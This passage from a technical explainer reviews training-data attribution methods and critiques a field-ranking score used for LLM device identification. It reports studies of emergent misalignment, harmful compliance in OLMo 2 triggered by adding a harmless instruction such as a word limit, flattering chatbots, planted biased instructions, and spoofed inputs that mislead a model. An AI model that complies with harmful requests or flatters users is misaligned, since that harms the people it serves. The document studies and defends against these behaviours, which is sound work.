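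The formula for Proxy CMI includes a conditional entropy, H(Y | X), but no third variable, such as the other fields. Despite its name, the score therefore doesn't measure conditional mutual information, and it can't show that two fields repeat each other or that a field adds nothing once the others are known.

The two halves also overlap. Since H(Y | X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y), stability can be rewritten as

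Stability(X) = 1 − H(Y)/log₂ K + I(X; Y)/log₂ K

The last term is ordinary plug-in mutual information on a different scale. Mahmood and colleagues chose AMI because fields such as hostnames have so many values that chance inflates their scores, but the stability half reintroduces the same bias. If the ten risk grades in the earlier lender example are equally common, the irrelevant state field gets a Proxy CMI of 0.056, higher than the 0.044 for previous default, the only relevant field.

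### Useless fields can outrank useful ones

Three simple fields show what the score rewards.

| Field | Stability | AMI | Proxy CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different value for every device | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A value that splits eight equally common vendors into two groups of four | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same value for every device, when label entropy is half its maximum | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the first field is a serial number, each value occurs once and so always goes with a single label. H(Y | X) is then zero and stability is 1. But this stays true however the labels are shuffled, so chance alone produces all of the mutual information, and AMI is 0. In a similar example from scikit-learn, four items belong to one class but each has its own cluster, and AMI is again 0.

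The second field is useful because it reduces the uncertainty about the vendor from 3 bits to 2. In a long log, each half of its score is one third, and it ranks below the serial number. If the vendors are equally common, a field with so few values would have to remove more than half of the uncertainty to rank above the serial number.

The constant field carries no information about which device is being identified, so its mutual information and AMI are zero, but it still scores above zero for stability whenever some vendors are more common than others. In one test set of 3,835 devices from 521 vendors, four vendors accounted for 41% of the devices. The vendor entropy was therefore at most about 6.4 bits, compared with 9.0 if all vendors were equally common, so a constant field would score at least 0.15 on that test set.

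Mahmood and colleagues allow other weights for the two halves of the score. If stability had no weight, the score would reduce to AMI, and both useless fields would get 0.

Stability may not have affected the ranking at all in their own procedure. They stored the models' answers, so identical prompts always got identical labels. If a prompt contains only one field, every device with the same value in that field gets the same label, so stability is 1 for every field. If they computed the scores from these single-field answers, Proxy CMI was ½ + ½ AMI.

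When a field completely determines the label, I(X; Y) equals H(Y). The field's AMI is then 1 if the model gives every value a different label, whether or not any label is correct, and it is lower if the model correctly gives several names for one company the same label. For example, if a field contains four equally common manufacturer names and the model repeats each name as the vendor, AMI is 1 even if all four companies make chips and none of them sells the device. If another field contains four equally common domains and the model correctly labels two as Amazon and two as Google, AMI is only about 0.5, because the field has 2 bits of entropy and the labels have 1.

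This input could have helped with the manufacturer field. But Mahmood and colleagues found that it identified the consumer brand for only 45 of the 243 test devices that had it (18.5%), so a model that copied it would usually have been wrong.

### The rankings and the tests

The manufacturer field had the highest Proxy CMI for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The DHCP hostname ranked higher for Llama 3.1 70B than for those two models.

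The interventions used the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a set of expert-labelled devices. Masking removed one field from the prompt, and spoofing replaced one field with misleading content. The table combines the results with the number of devices that have each field. The column for devices with the field is a rough calculation that assumes masking an empty field has no effect.

| Field | Devices with the field, out of 245 | Predictions changed by masking | Changed among devices with the field | Accuracy drop, in points | Predictions changed by spoofing |
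|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 243 | 31.4% | 32% | 24.8 | 59.4% |
| Contacted hostnames | 245 | 17.1% | 17% | 11.9 | 40.6% |
| User label | 51 | 10.5% | 50% | 4.3 | 46.3% |
| Network discovery | 72 | 8.6% | 29% | 6.2 | 61.7% |
| DHCP hostname | 35 | 8.1% | 57% | 5.2 | 28.0% |
| User agent | 66 | 5.7% | 21% | 2.9 | 30.3% |

For 49% of the devices, removing any single field left the prediction unchanged. The model may still have used those fields, because one field can make up for the loss of another. The shares of predictions that changed when each field was removed add up to 81%, so for the other 51% of devices, an average of 1.6 fields each changed the prediction when removed.

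The top two inputs are clear, but the order of the rest depends on whether one measures changed predictions or lost accuracy. Removing the user label changed more predictions than removing the network-discovery data, but lowered accuracy less. This can happen because some changes correct an error or replace one wrong vendor with another, and neither lowers accuracy. Since attribution concerns what the model outputs, the share of changed predictions is the better measure here.

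The differences are also small. Mahmood and colleagues describe a test set of 245 devices, but their masking percentages correspond to whole numbers of devices only if the total is smaller, such as 210. With 210 devices, the accuracy drops for network discovery, DHCP hostname and user label are 13, 11 and 9 devices, so a few different devices in the test set could have reversed their order.

Missing data changes the ranking much more. Consumer Reports' *Improving IoT Inspector (Part 2)* notes that some devices don't respond to discovery requests, and that some volunteers don't run the program long enough to record a DHCP hostname. The DHCP hostname ranks fifth across all devices but first among those that have one, and in that group the contacted hostnames fall from second place to last.

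An investigator who wants to know which field matters most across a network should use the average over all devices. For a single device, the figures for devices that have the field are more relevant. Proxy CMI produces only one ranking per model, so an investigator can't use it for both purposes.

### Why masking and spoofing disagree

Network discovery ranks first under spoofing but fourth under masking. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.54 when masking is measured by changed predictions and 0.49 when it is measured by lost accuracy. With six fields, about 15% of random orderings would reach at least 0.54.

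Masking and spoofing intervene in different ways, and missing fields probably widen the gap between their results. Only 72 of the 245 devices (29%) have any network-discovery data, but spoofing this field changed 61.7% of predictions. If the spoofed devices came from the same set, many of them must have received a field they previously lacked. Masking measures how much the model depends on the data a device provides, while spoofing also measures how easily false data in an empty field changes the model's predictions.

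For someone trying to find a hidden camera, the second risk may be more important. The camera's owner could add a false broadcast, and a field that is usually empty would then have a large effect. A score based on ordinary records contains little information about this effect, because the records don't show how the model responds to deliberately falsified data.

### How much do the tests support the ranking?

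Mahmood and colleagues describe the removal results as consistent with Proxy CMI, because the manufacturer field and the contacted hostnames are the strongest signals in both. Removing the manufacturer field lowered accuracy by 25.6 points and removing the contacted hostnames lowered it by 13.5, close to the drops of 24.8 and 11.9 points in the masking test. Both tests withheld one field at a time from the fine-tuned model on the same expert-labelled devices, so they count as a single check of the ranking.

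That check covers only six fields. A random ranking would put the same two fields in the top two places one time in 15. Ranking the fields by how many devices have them would also put these two on top, since the manufacturer field and the contacted hostnames are the only ones that nearly every device has. This ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the ranking by masking, higher than the correlation between masking and spoofing. Before relying on Proxy CMI, an investigator would want it to do better than this count.

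Mahmood and colleagues also used different models for the score and the interventions. They computed Proxy CMI for three large models that answered from one field at a time, then removed fields from a smaller model that was fine-tuned on thousands of examples and normally saw all the fields together. Fine-tuning can teach a model that a certain chip maker usually supplies a certain brand, so the manufacturer field may be much more useful to the fine-tuned model than to one that just repeats the company's name. The model most closely related to the fine-tuned one is Llama 3.1 70B, for which the DHCP hostname moved up the ranking.

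Even for a single model, the two procedures would measure different things. Giving the model one field at a time measures what that field contributes on its own, including information that the other fields also contain. Removing the field from a complete prompt measures only what the remaining fields can't replace.

The check is also partly circular, because proxy CMI influenced the votes used to produce the training labels. If the manufacturer field had a high weight in those votes, the labels would agree with it more often, and the fine-tuned model would learn to rely on it. Removing the field would then reduce accuracy sharply, partly because the score had influenced the labels.

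Removing the manufacturer field had the largest average effect on the fine-tuned model, and Proxy CMI also ranked that field first for two of the three models. These results don't show that the score can rank the other fields or predict the effect of false data.

A better test would mask each field in turn for the same three models that supplied the scores. Each device needs one query with all the fields and six with one field missing, so 245 devices need 1,715 queries per model. At the average speed and price that Mahmood and colleagues report for their labelling stage, this would take about 21 minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The single-field approach also needs up to six queries per device, so it saves very little unless someone has already collected the answers for another purpose.

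## Can cheap scores find the training examples behind a behaviour?

A developer whose chatbot has begun to flatter its users can test one training example directly by removing it, training the model again and measuring the change. If F(S) is the behaviour after training on the whole set S, the effect of a group of examples A is

δ(A) = F(S) − F(S without A)

When A contains a single example, this is its leave-one-out effect. Even this test is noisy, because the initial weights and example order are usually random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The developer can average over many runs, or fix the initial weights and order so that only the data vary, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) does. If they are fixed, the result applies to one particular run.

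Retraining once for each of a million examples is infeasible, so every practical score either approximates δ or replaces it with another quantity.

### Influence functions

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions to statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a behaviour φ as

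I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on z, and both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the trained parameters would shift if z had slightly more weight. Multiplying by ∇φ turns that shift into a change in behaviour. Removing one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so φ should change by about −I(z)/n.

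Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which it fits to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of ½(θ − z)². The trained value of θ is their mean, 4, and we take φ to be this value. H is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is 6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the mean by 6/4 = 1.5. The mean actually falls by 2, so the prediction is 25% too small. With 1,000 numbers, it would be 0.1% too small.

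The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of a language model. For a model with a billion parameters, H also has a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that influence functions are very sensitive to randomness in retraining and tend to miss the effects of groups, such as two training examples that state the same fact.

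Better accuracy is possible but takes far more computation. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a method called MAGIC calculates the exact influence function by differentiating through the whole training run. Its predictions are nearly perfect, but it needs a separate backward pass through the full run for each prediction being explained. *MathaMAGICal* found that MAGIC's validity depends on the training recipe, because the calculation requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data.

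TRAK saves computation by treating the trained model as linear in its parameters and compressing the gradients by random projection (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

### The linear datamodeling score

To check a set of attribution scores, researchers can train models on random subsets of the data and see whether the scores predict the results. Let τᵢ be the score of example i and D₁, …, D_m the subsets. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is

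LDS = Spearman correlation of F(Dⱼ) with Σ τᵢ, summed over every i in Dⱼ

Suppose the scores predict that four retrained models will show a behaviour in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the measured order is 2, 1, 3, 4. The LDS is then 0.8. A perfect prediction gives 1, and scores unrelated to the behaviour average 0.

In practice, LDS values are much lower than 1. *Small-to-Large Generalization* reports a highest value of 0.21 for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Randomness in training keeps the LDS below 1 however good the attribution scores are, and the rest of the gap comes from the attribution methods.

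The LDS also averages over the whole list. If each subset contains half the data, it will usually contain about half of any method's top hundred examples, so the LDS is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer deleted all hundred. Deleting them and retraining is a better test for someone who wants to remove a behaviour.

### When word overlap is enough

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues looked for the training sentences behind facts that a model could state. Their baseline was BM25, a search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Although BM25 doesn't use the model at all, it performed about as well as the influence-based methods, and sometimes better.

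The result depends partly on how Akyürek and colleagues defined a correct sentence. They counted a sentence as correct if it expressed the same fact as the query, and did not retrain to check whether the model had learned the fact from that sentence. Sentences that express the same fact tend to share names and other rare words, which favours BM25.

*FASTTRACK* (2024) shows how a search for supporting training examples can fail. For a query stating that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25's second result gave the figure as 95 million, which contradicts the query. BM25's precision and recall fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the text. TracIn, which sums the dot products of training and test gradients over several checkpoints, similarly missed examples that supported the right fact but phrased the question differently.

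Later comparisons have not settled the matter. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. BM25 won, for example, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which traced facts through a pretraining corpus.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) leaked mathematics problems from a benchmark into a model's training data and then searched for the copies. A text encoder called AirRep found 89.8% of the leaked copies for problems the model had memorised and 94.2% for problems it had not. AirRep was therefore matching text, and its success does not show whether training on a copy affected the model.

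### How an influence function becomes a projection

A chatbot can flatter in many different words, so the influence on one reply may be the wrong thing to measure. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and remarks about identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked the reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

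Concept Influence instead treats the behaviour as the activation projection v·a(x_test) and measures each training example's effect on it. Here a(x_test) is the model's activation vector on a test prompt, and v is a direction in the activations that represents a trait, such as malice. Researchers often obtain such a direction by subtracting the average activations on replies without the trait from those on replies with it. Runjin Chen and colleagues named these directions persona vectors in 2025.

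Kowal and colleagues show how this score reduces to a simple dot product. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇φ = J_testᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J_trainᵀ g. The influence is then

I(z) = −vᵀ J_test H⁻¹ J_trainᵀ g

Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign for concepts, but with it a positive score means that training on z should strengthen the trait. Four replacements follow:

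1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀ M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ. This ignores differences in curvature, so it can exaggerate changes that the rest of the training data would resist. Kowal and colleagues note that this common shortcut has had mixed results.
2. Replace M, the cross-input kernel, with the identity matrix as well, which leaves −vᵀ g. M describes how a parameter change that alters the activations on the training example also alters them on the test prompt. Without M, the test prompt disappears from the formula.
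3. Replace −g with an activation difference, which gives vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]. Here x is the training prompt, y is the training reply and y′ is the reply that the model would write itself. This is the projection difference that Chen and colleagues had already proposed.
4. Drop the model's own reply, which leaves vᵀ a(x, y). Kowal and colleagues call this the vector filter.

None of these replacements comes with an error bound, and the third isn't even a standard approximation. Training pushes the activations in the direction that makes y more likely, which need not be the direction from one text's average activations to another's.

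The effect of the last replacement is easier to see with invented projections for two training examples:

| | Training reply | Model's own reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Example 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

The vector filter ranks example 1 higher. But the model already replies as in example 1, so training on it would change the model little. The projection difference ranks example 2 higher.

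### Do the projections find harmful examples?

Kowal and colleagues tested all these scores on emergent misalignment, the wider bad behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. They used four fine-tuning sets, containing misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems. Half of each set was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, trained again and had a language model rate the new model's malice from 0 to 100.

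The simpler scores were much faster to compute. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time the two gradient methods also need to estimate the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

Concept Influence did best on all four sets. The projections beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the harmful text resembles the behaviour being measured. On the faulty mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the influence methods. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, so its activations may barely align with the direction for malice, even if training on it makes the model more malicious elsewhere. Any such effect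 would come through parameters shared by faulty mathematics and malicious text, and replacing M in the derivation discarded the information about that sharing.

Training on only the selected examples could also produce a stronger effect than training on the full dataset. Training on the full set of insecure code produced a malice score near 1, while training on only the highest-ranked part produced a score about ten times as high.

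Kowal and colleagues then tried ordinary data from OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B-Base on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but a malice score of 0.8.

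That is an impressive saving in data, but it is weaker evidence for the ranking. Malice rose by less than two points out of 100 in total, from 0.5 in the untrained model, so training on less data could explain part of the lower score. The natural comparison would be a random 5% of the data.

### Mislabelled preference pairs in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) investigated a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, a language model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. A late training stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. After this stage, the model sometimes obeyed harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The version from before DPO almost always refused such requests.

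Their method compares two kinds of activation difference, all measured in the version from before DPO:

1. For each of 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, subtract the average activations on a harmless reply from those on a harmful one. The mean of these differences is the probe.
2. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, subtract the average activations on the rejected reply from those on the chosen reply.
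3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors.

The score for a pair is very similar to the projection difference, but it uses the rejected reply instead of the model's own. Xiao and Aranguri checked the probe by adding it to the earlier model's activations. This raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 29%, but only when the extra instruction was present.

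They compared it with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to fine-tuned language models, and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the chosen reply was than the rejected one. For each ranking, they either deleted the top pairs or swapped their labels so that the rejected reply became the chosen one, and then repeated DPO. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on 120 test prompts, which was 7.6% when no pairs were changed.

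| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Deleting the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful replies by 63%, and swapping them reduced harmful replies by 78%. These were the best results for deletion and swapping. But LESS and the judge did better than the probe when only 3,000 pairs were deleted, and swapping the probe's top 12,000 pairs worked less well than swapping 12,000 random pairs.

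Swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful replies by 35%, so much of the 78% reduction may not depend on finding the right pairs. Random deletion gave results from 6.7% to 8.2%, which suggests retraining alone can move the figure by about a percentage point. The published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

The highest-ranked pairs make the causal explanation more convincing. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, describes the top five. In each, the prompt is a request for crude, explicit or mocking material, and the chosen reply complies while the rejected one refuses. The bottom five show the reverse. The preference data apparently rewarded compliance with such requests by mistake.

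Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 replies to each from two models, both with and without the extra instruction, for a total of 3.2 million replies. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so its full cost is also higher, but the toxicity judge didn't need them.

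The ranking can also point to a source instead of single examples. Twenty language models wrote the replies in the preference data, and a few of them supplied far more than their share of the top-ranked pairs. Removing everything from the four worst models cut harmful replies by about 85% with a variant that compares each pair with all 150 differences and keeps the highest similarity. The reduction was 69% with the ordinary probe.

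### Behaviours that filtering leaves in place

Filtering was much less successful on OLMo 3, a later model in the same family. Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on about 25,000 examples of ordinary assistant data, then looked for the examples behind habits such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by an influence function, two activation scores and a language model's judgement, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

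The methods themselves were not at fault, since each beat random removal when the same researchers tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the top half of each ranking cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 12.2% with the influence function, 2.7% with an activation probe and zero with the judge, compared with 13.9% for random removal.

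A likely explanation is that no small group of examples had taught the habits. Training on coding problems alone also brought out many of these habits, so fine-tuning may have moved OLMo 3 into an assistant role it had learned in earlier training, which included a good deal of assistant-style text. Alternatively, the whole dataset may carry traces of each habit that are too faint to filter out.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing its top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding them back to the coding data restored it. This fits the OLMo 2 result, where the behaviour also involved refusing or complying and the responsible pairs were easy to recognise.

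Removing all bold type from the training data did not make the model use it less, but this result is still in doubt. An informal replication found that removing it from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it, and that the model used bold type in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, not 29%. The main experiments also used only 1% of the full fine-tuning data. Still, the broader problem extends beyond OLMo 3. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting data.

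### Learning from models that already exist

A developer can also avoid retraining by comparing models that other people have trained. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, took 90 language models from a public leaderboard and measured each one's loss on text from tens of thousands of websites. For each site, they correlated the losses with the models' scores on a benchmark. If models that predict a site's text well also tend to do well on the benchmark, the site goes into the training data. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss.)

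This is plain correlation, with all the weaknesses described earlier. A larger model may have both a lower loss on almost every site and a higher benchmark score, whatever it was trained on. With only 90 models, the highest correlation among 10,000 unrelated sites would be about 0.4 by chance.

Thrush and colleagues therefore tested the selection by training new models with 160 million parameters. Their data gave better results on all eight benchmarks than DSIR, an earlier method that selects text resembling a target. Their selection also matched a hand-built classifier, which was the best selector from another project. The experiment supports the selection as a whole but does not show that any particular site helped.

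### Small models in place of large ones

Training many small models takes less computation than training many large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that lowered a small model's loss also lowered a large model's. Losses for a 57-million-parameter model correlated highly with those for a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less computation. This held even on tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. With 370 times less computation, the agreement weakened on two of six test sets, both for question answering.

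Those correlations are based on ten datasets, including Wikipedia and other whole sources of text that differ widely from one another. The same researchers ran a harder test, attribution to single examples, on image classifiers. They calculated TRAK scores on small networks and used them to predict a large network's behaviour on ImageNet. Even when the small networks were 1,000 times smaller, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19.

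The design of the small model matters more than its size. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, used stand-ins for an image classifier called ResNet-9:

| Stand-in | Parameters relative to ResNet-9 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 itself | 100% | 0.32 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 25% | 0.28 |
| TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 5.5% | 0.14 |
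| ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| Simple network without convolutions | 4.1% | 0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stand-in should come from the same family as the target. But ResNet-18 did worse than a plain convolutional network even though it shares the ResNet name, so a shared family name is not enough to choose a stand-in. Training the stand-ins to imitate the target's outputs barely helped; two models can give similar outputs and still have different gradients.

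An auditor who doesn't know a commercial model's architecture therefore has little basis for choosing a stand-in, but one who knows it may not need to train the stand-in. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, TRAK scores had an LDS of 0.18 when computed from the model before fine-tuning and 0.16 when computed from the fine-tuned model. However, the LDS tests predictions about models trained in a certain way, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can't show whether the scores explain one particular trained model.

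### Recovering single examples from subsets

STRIDE, the method that Dagli and colleagues propose, estimates the effects of large groups of examples and works back to individual ones. It assumes that effects add up, so that a group's effect on a prediction is the sum of its members' effects. If yₖ is the effect of group k and Mₖᵢ is 1 when example i belongs to it, then

y ≈ M w

where w contains the unknown effects of the examples. There are far fewer groups than examples, so many different w would fit. STRIDE chooses one with LASSO, as ContextCite does for sentences in a prompt, on the assumption that only a few examples matter. By the estimate of Dagli and colleagues, finding 50 influential examples among 11.4 million takes roughly 617 groups, and they used 1,000.

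Retraining a language model 1,000 times would take too much compute, so STRIDE learns a small adjustment for each group from the activations of a single fixed model. The adjustment is meant to make the group's own texts more likely without changing the likelihood of other texts. A further penalty pushes the adjustments to be additive.

The adjustments are learned from the texts in each group, without any retrained model as a target. Dagli and colleagues describe the method as grounded in actual retraining, but that link is an assumption that has to be tested with the LDS. The table shows the results for a model with 1.38 billion parameters.

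| Method | Based on | LDS | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.09 | 8.3 |
| LoGRA | Gradients | 0.11 | 52.3 |
| GTE | Similarity of text embeddings | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| STRIDE | Adjustments for groups | 0.17 | 9.9 |

STRIDE did best, and a general-purpose text embedding beat the gradient method in a fraction of the time. The embedding did not keep this advantage over gradients in fine-tuning. On the instruction dataset FLAN, GTE had an LDS of 0.01 and TF-IDF had 0.03, while the gradient methods scored between 0.13 and 0.20. AirRep beat STRIDE on FLAN and on a set of safety data.

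STRIDE also depends on effects being concentrated in a few examples. If OLMo 3's habits come from the whole dataset, LASSO could still return a short, misleading list of examples for them.

### Influence under training randomness

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show how much chance can affect an example's score. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples. One of them had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

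An average over runs would be steadier, but it can hide differences that matter. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect. The average gain is the same, but a developer who will train once should remove the first example, and one who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

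Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by a hypothesis test. Given the result of a training run, how well could someone tell whether the example was in the data? Let α be the probability of wrongly concluding that it was absent, and β the probability of wrongly concluding that it was present. Their measure is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If both errors occur half the time, the test is no better than a coin toss and μ is 0. If both occur 16% of the time, μ is about 2.

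Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm uses one run and treats its checkpoints as repeated measurements. At each checkpoint, it compares the test gradient with the gradients of two batches, one with the example and one without. LESS uses similar gradients but keeps only their average, so it can miss an example whose effect is strong at a few checkpoints and weak at the rest.

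To test this, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden to the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, while the top 20% of LESS's ranking contained 44%. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less relative to their size. One biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS.

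On mislabelled digits, f-INE performed almost the same as TracIn, so its advantage may depend on the task. The algorithm tries many thresholds for telling the two sets of measurements apart and keeps the most extreme μ. Like the plug-in estimate of mutual information, this pushes the scores of irrelevant examples away from zero. A developer could estimate that error by scoring examples that the model never trained on.

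## Can correlations in preference data and rewards predict what training will teach?

A developer who has not yet trained a model wants to know what a whole preference dataset will teach it. Ranking single pairs, as in the last section, doesn't answer this. The simplest forecast compares how often a feature appears on each side of the pairs:

gap = share of chosen responses with the feature − share of rejected responses with the feature

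Suppose 45% of chosen responses contain a bulleted list, compared with 30% of rejected ones. This 15-point gap comes entirely from pairs in which only one response has a list, because all other pairs contribute equally to both percentages. If 25% of pairs have a list only in the chosen response and 10% only in the rejected one, the response with the list is chosen in 71% of the pairs where only one has a list.

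The gap and the win rate can rank features differently. If exactly one response contains emoji in 2% of pairs, and that response always wins, emoji have a win rate of 100% but a gap of only 2 percentage points. The win rate measures how strong a preference is, while the gap also reflects how many pairs show it, so the gap better predicts an overall change.

A feature can have a large gap even if no annotator cares about it. For example, annotators may choose accurate answers, and accurate answers may tend to contain lists. This would be a serious flaw in a study of what annotators want, but it matters less in a forecast of training, because a model trained on the pairs can also learn to write lists.

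### Discovering the features

Someone has to decide which features to count, and a hand-written list will miss surprises. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, learn the features from the pairs themselves:

1. Convert both responses to text embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning) and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
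3. Have a language model describe each feature from five pairs where it is strong, and keep the features whose descriptions also fit new pairs.
4. Estimate each feature's relation to the annotators' choices by logistic regression.

The regression is

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(a + bz + cℓ)

where z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient b therefore describes the preference for the feature between responses of similar length. The table shows some of the results for public datasets.

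| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer them when a request is violent or illegal. A developer who mixes the two datasets may therefore be training on conflicting signals.

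To check how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the annotators' choices on seven datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 32 features had an average AUC of 0.672, while a reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned to predict preferences, reached 0.766. They report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The two averages give 65%, so the published figure may be an average of separate ratios. The features also achieve 84% of the original embeddings' improvement over guessing. This percentage is higher because the embeddings predict choices less well than the reward model.

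Neither percentage measures how well the features predict what training will teach. In a more relevant test, researchers used the anti-refusal feature to find harmful LMArena examples and changed their labels. Training on the corrected data improved the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 37% without lowering overall performance.

### The covariance rule

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training then adjusts the language model π to maximise

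E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's replies, and it measures how far the model has moved from its starting version π₀. A larger β makes moving more costly. At the optimum, r − β log(π/π₀) has the same value for every reply to a prompt, which gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Now suppose a developer edits the reward by adding tg(x, y), where t is a small number. The new average of a feature f is

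m(t) = E[f exp(tg/β)] / E[exp(tg/β)]

with both averages taken over replies from the old optimum. Differentiating at t = 0 gives

m′(0) = (E[fg] − E[f] E[g])/β = Cov(f, g)/β

A small edit g therefore changes the feature's average by about Cov(f, g)/β. For example, suppose 20% of replies contain a list, the developer adds a bonus of 0.05 for lists, and β is 0.1. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008, and dividing it by 0.1 gives an increase of 0.08, so the forecast is that 28% of replies will contain a list. The exact figure is 29.2%, found by multiplying the original odds of a list, 0.25, by exp(0.05/0.1) and converting the result back to a probability.

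| Bonus | Forecast share with lists | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 29.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 116% | 99% |

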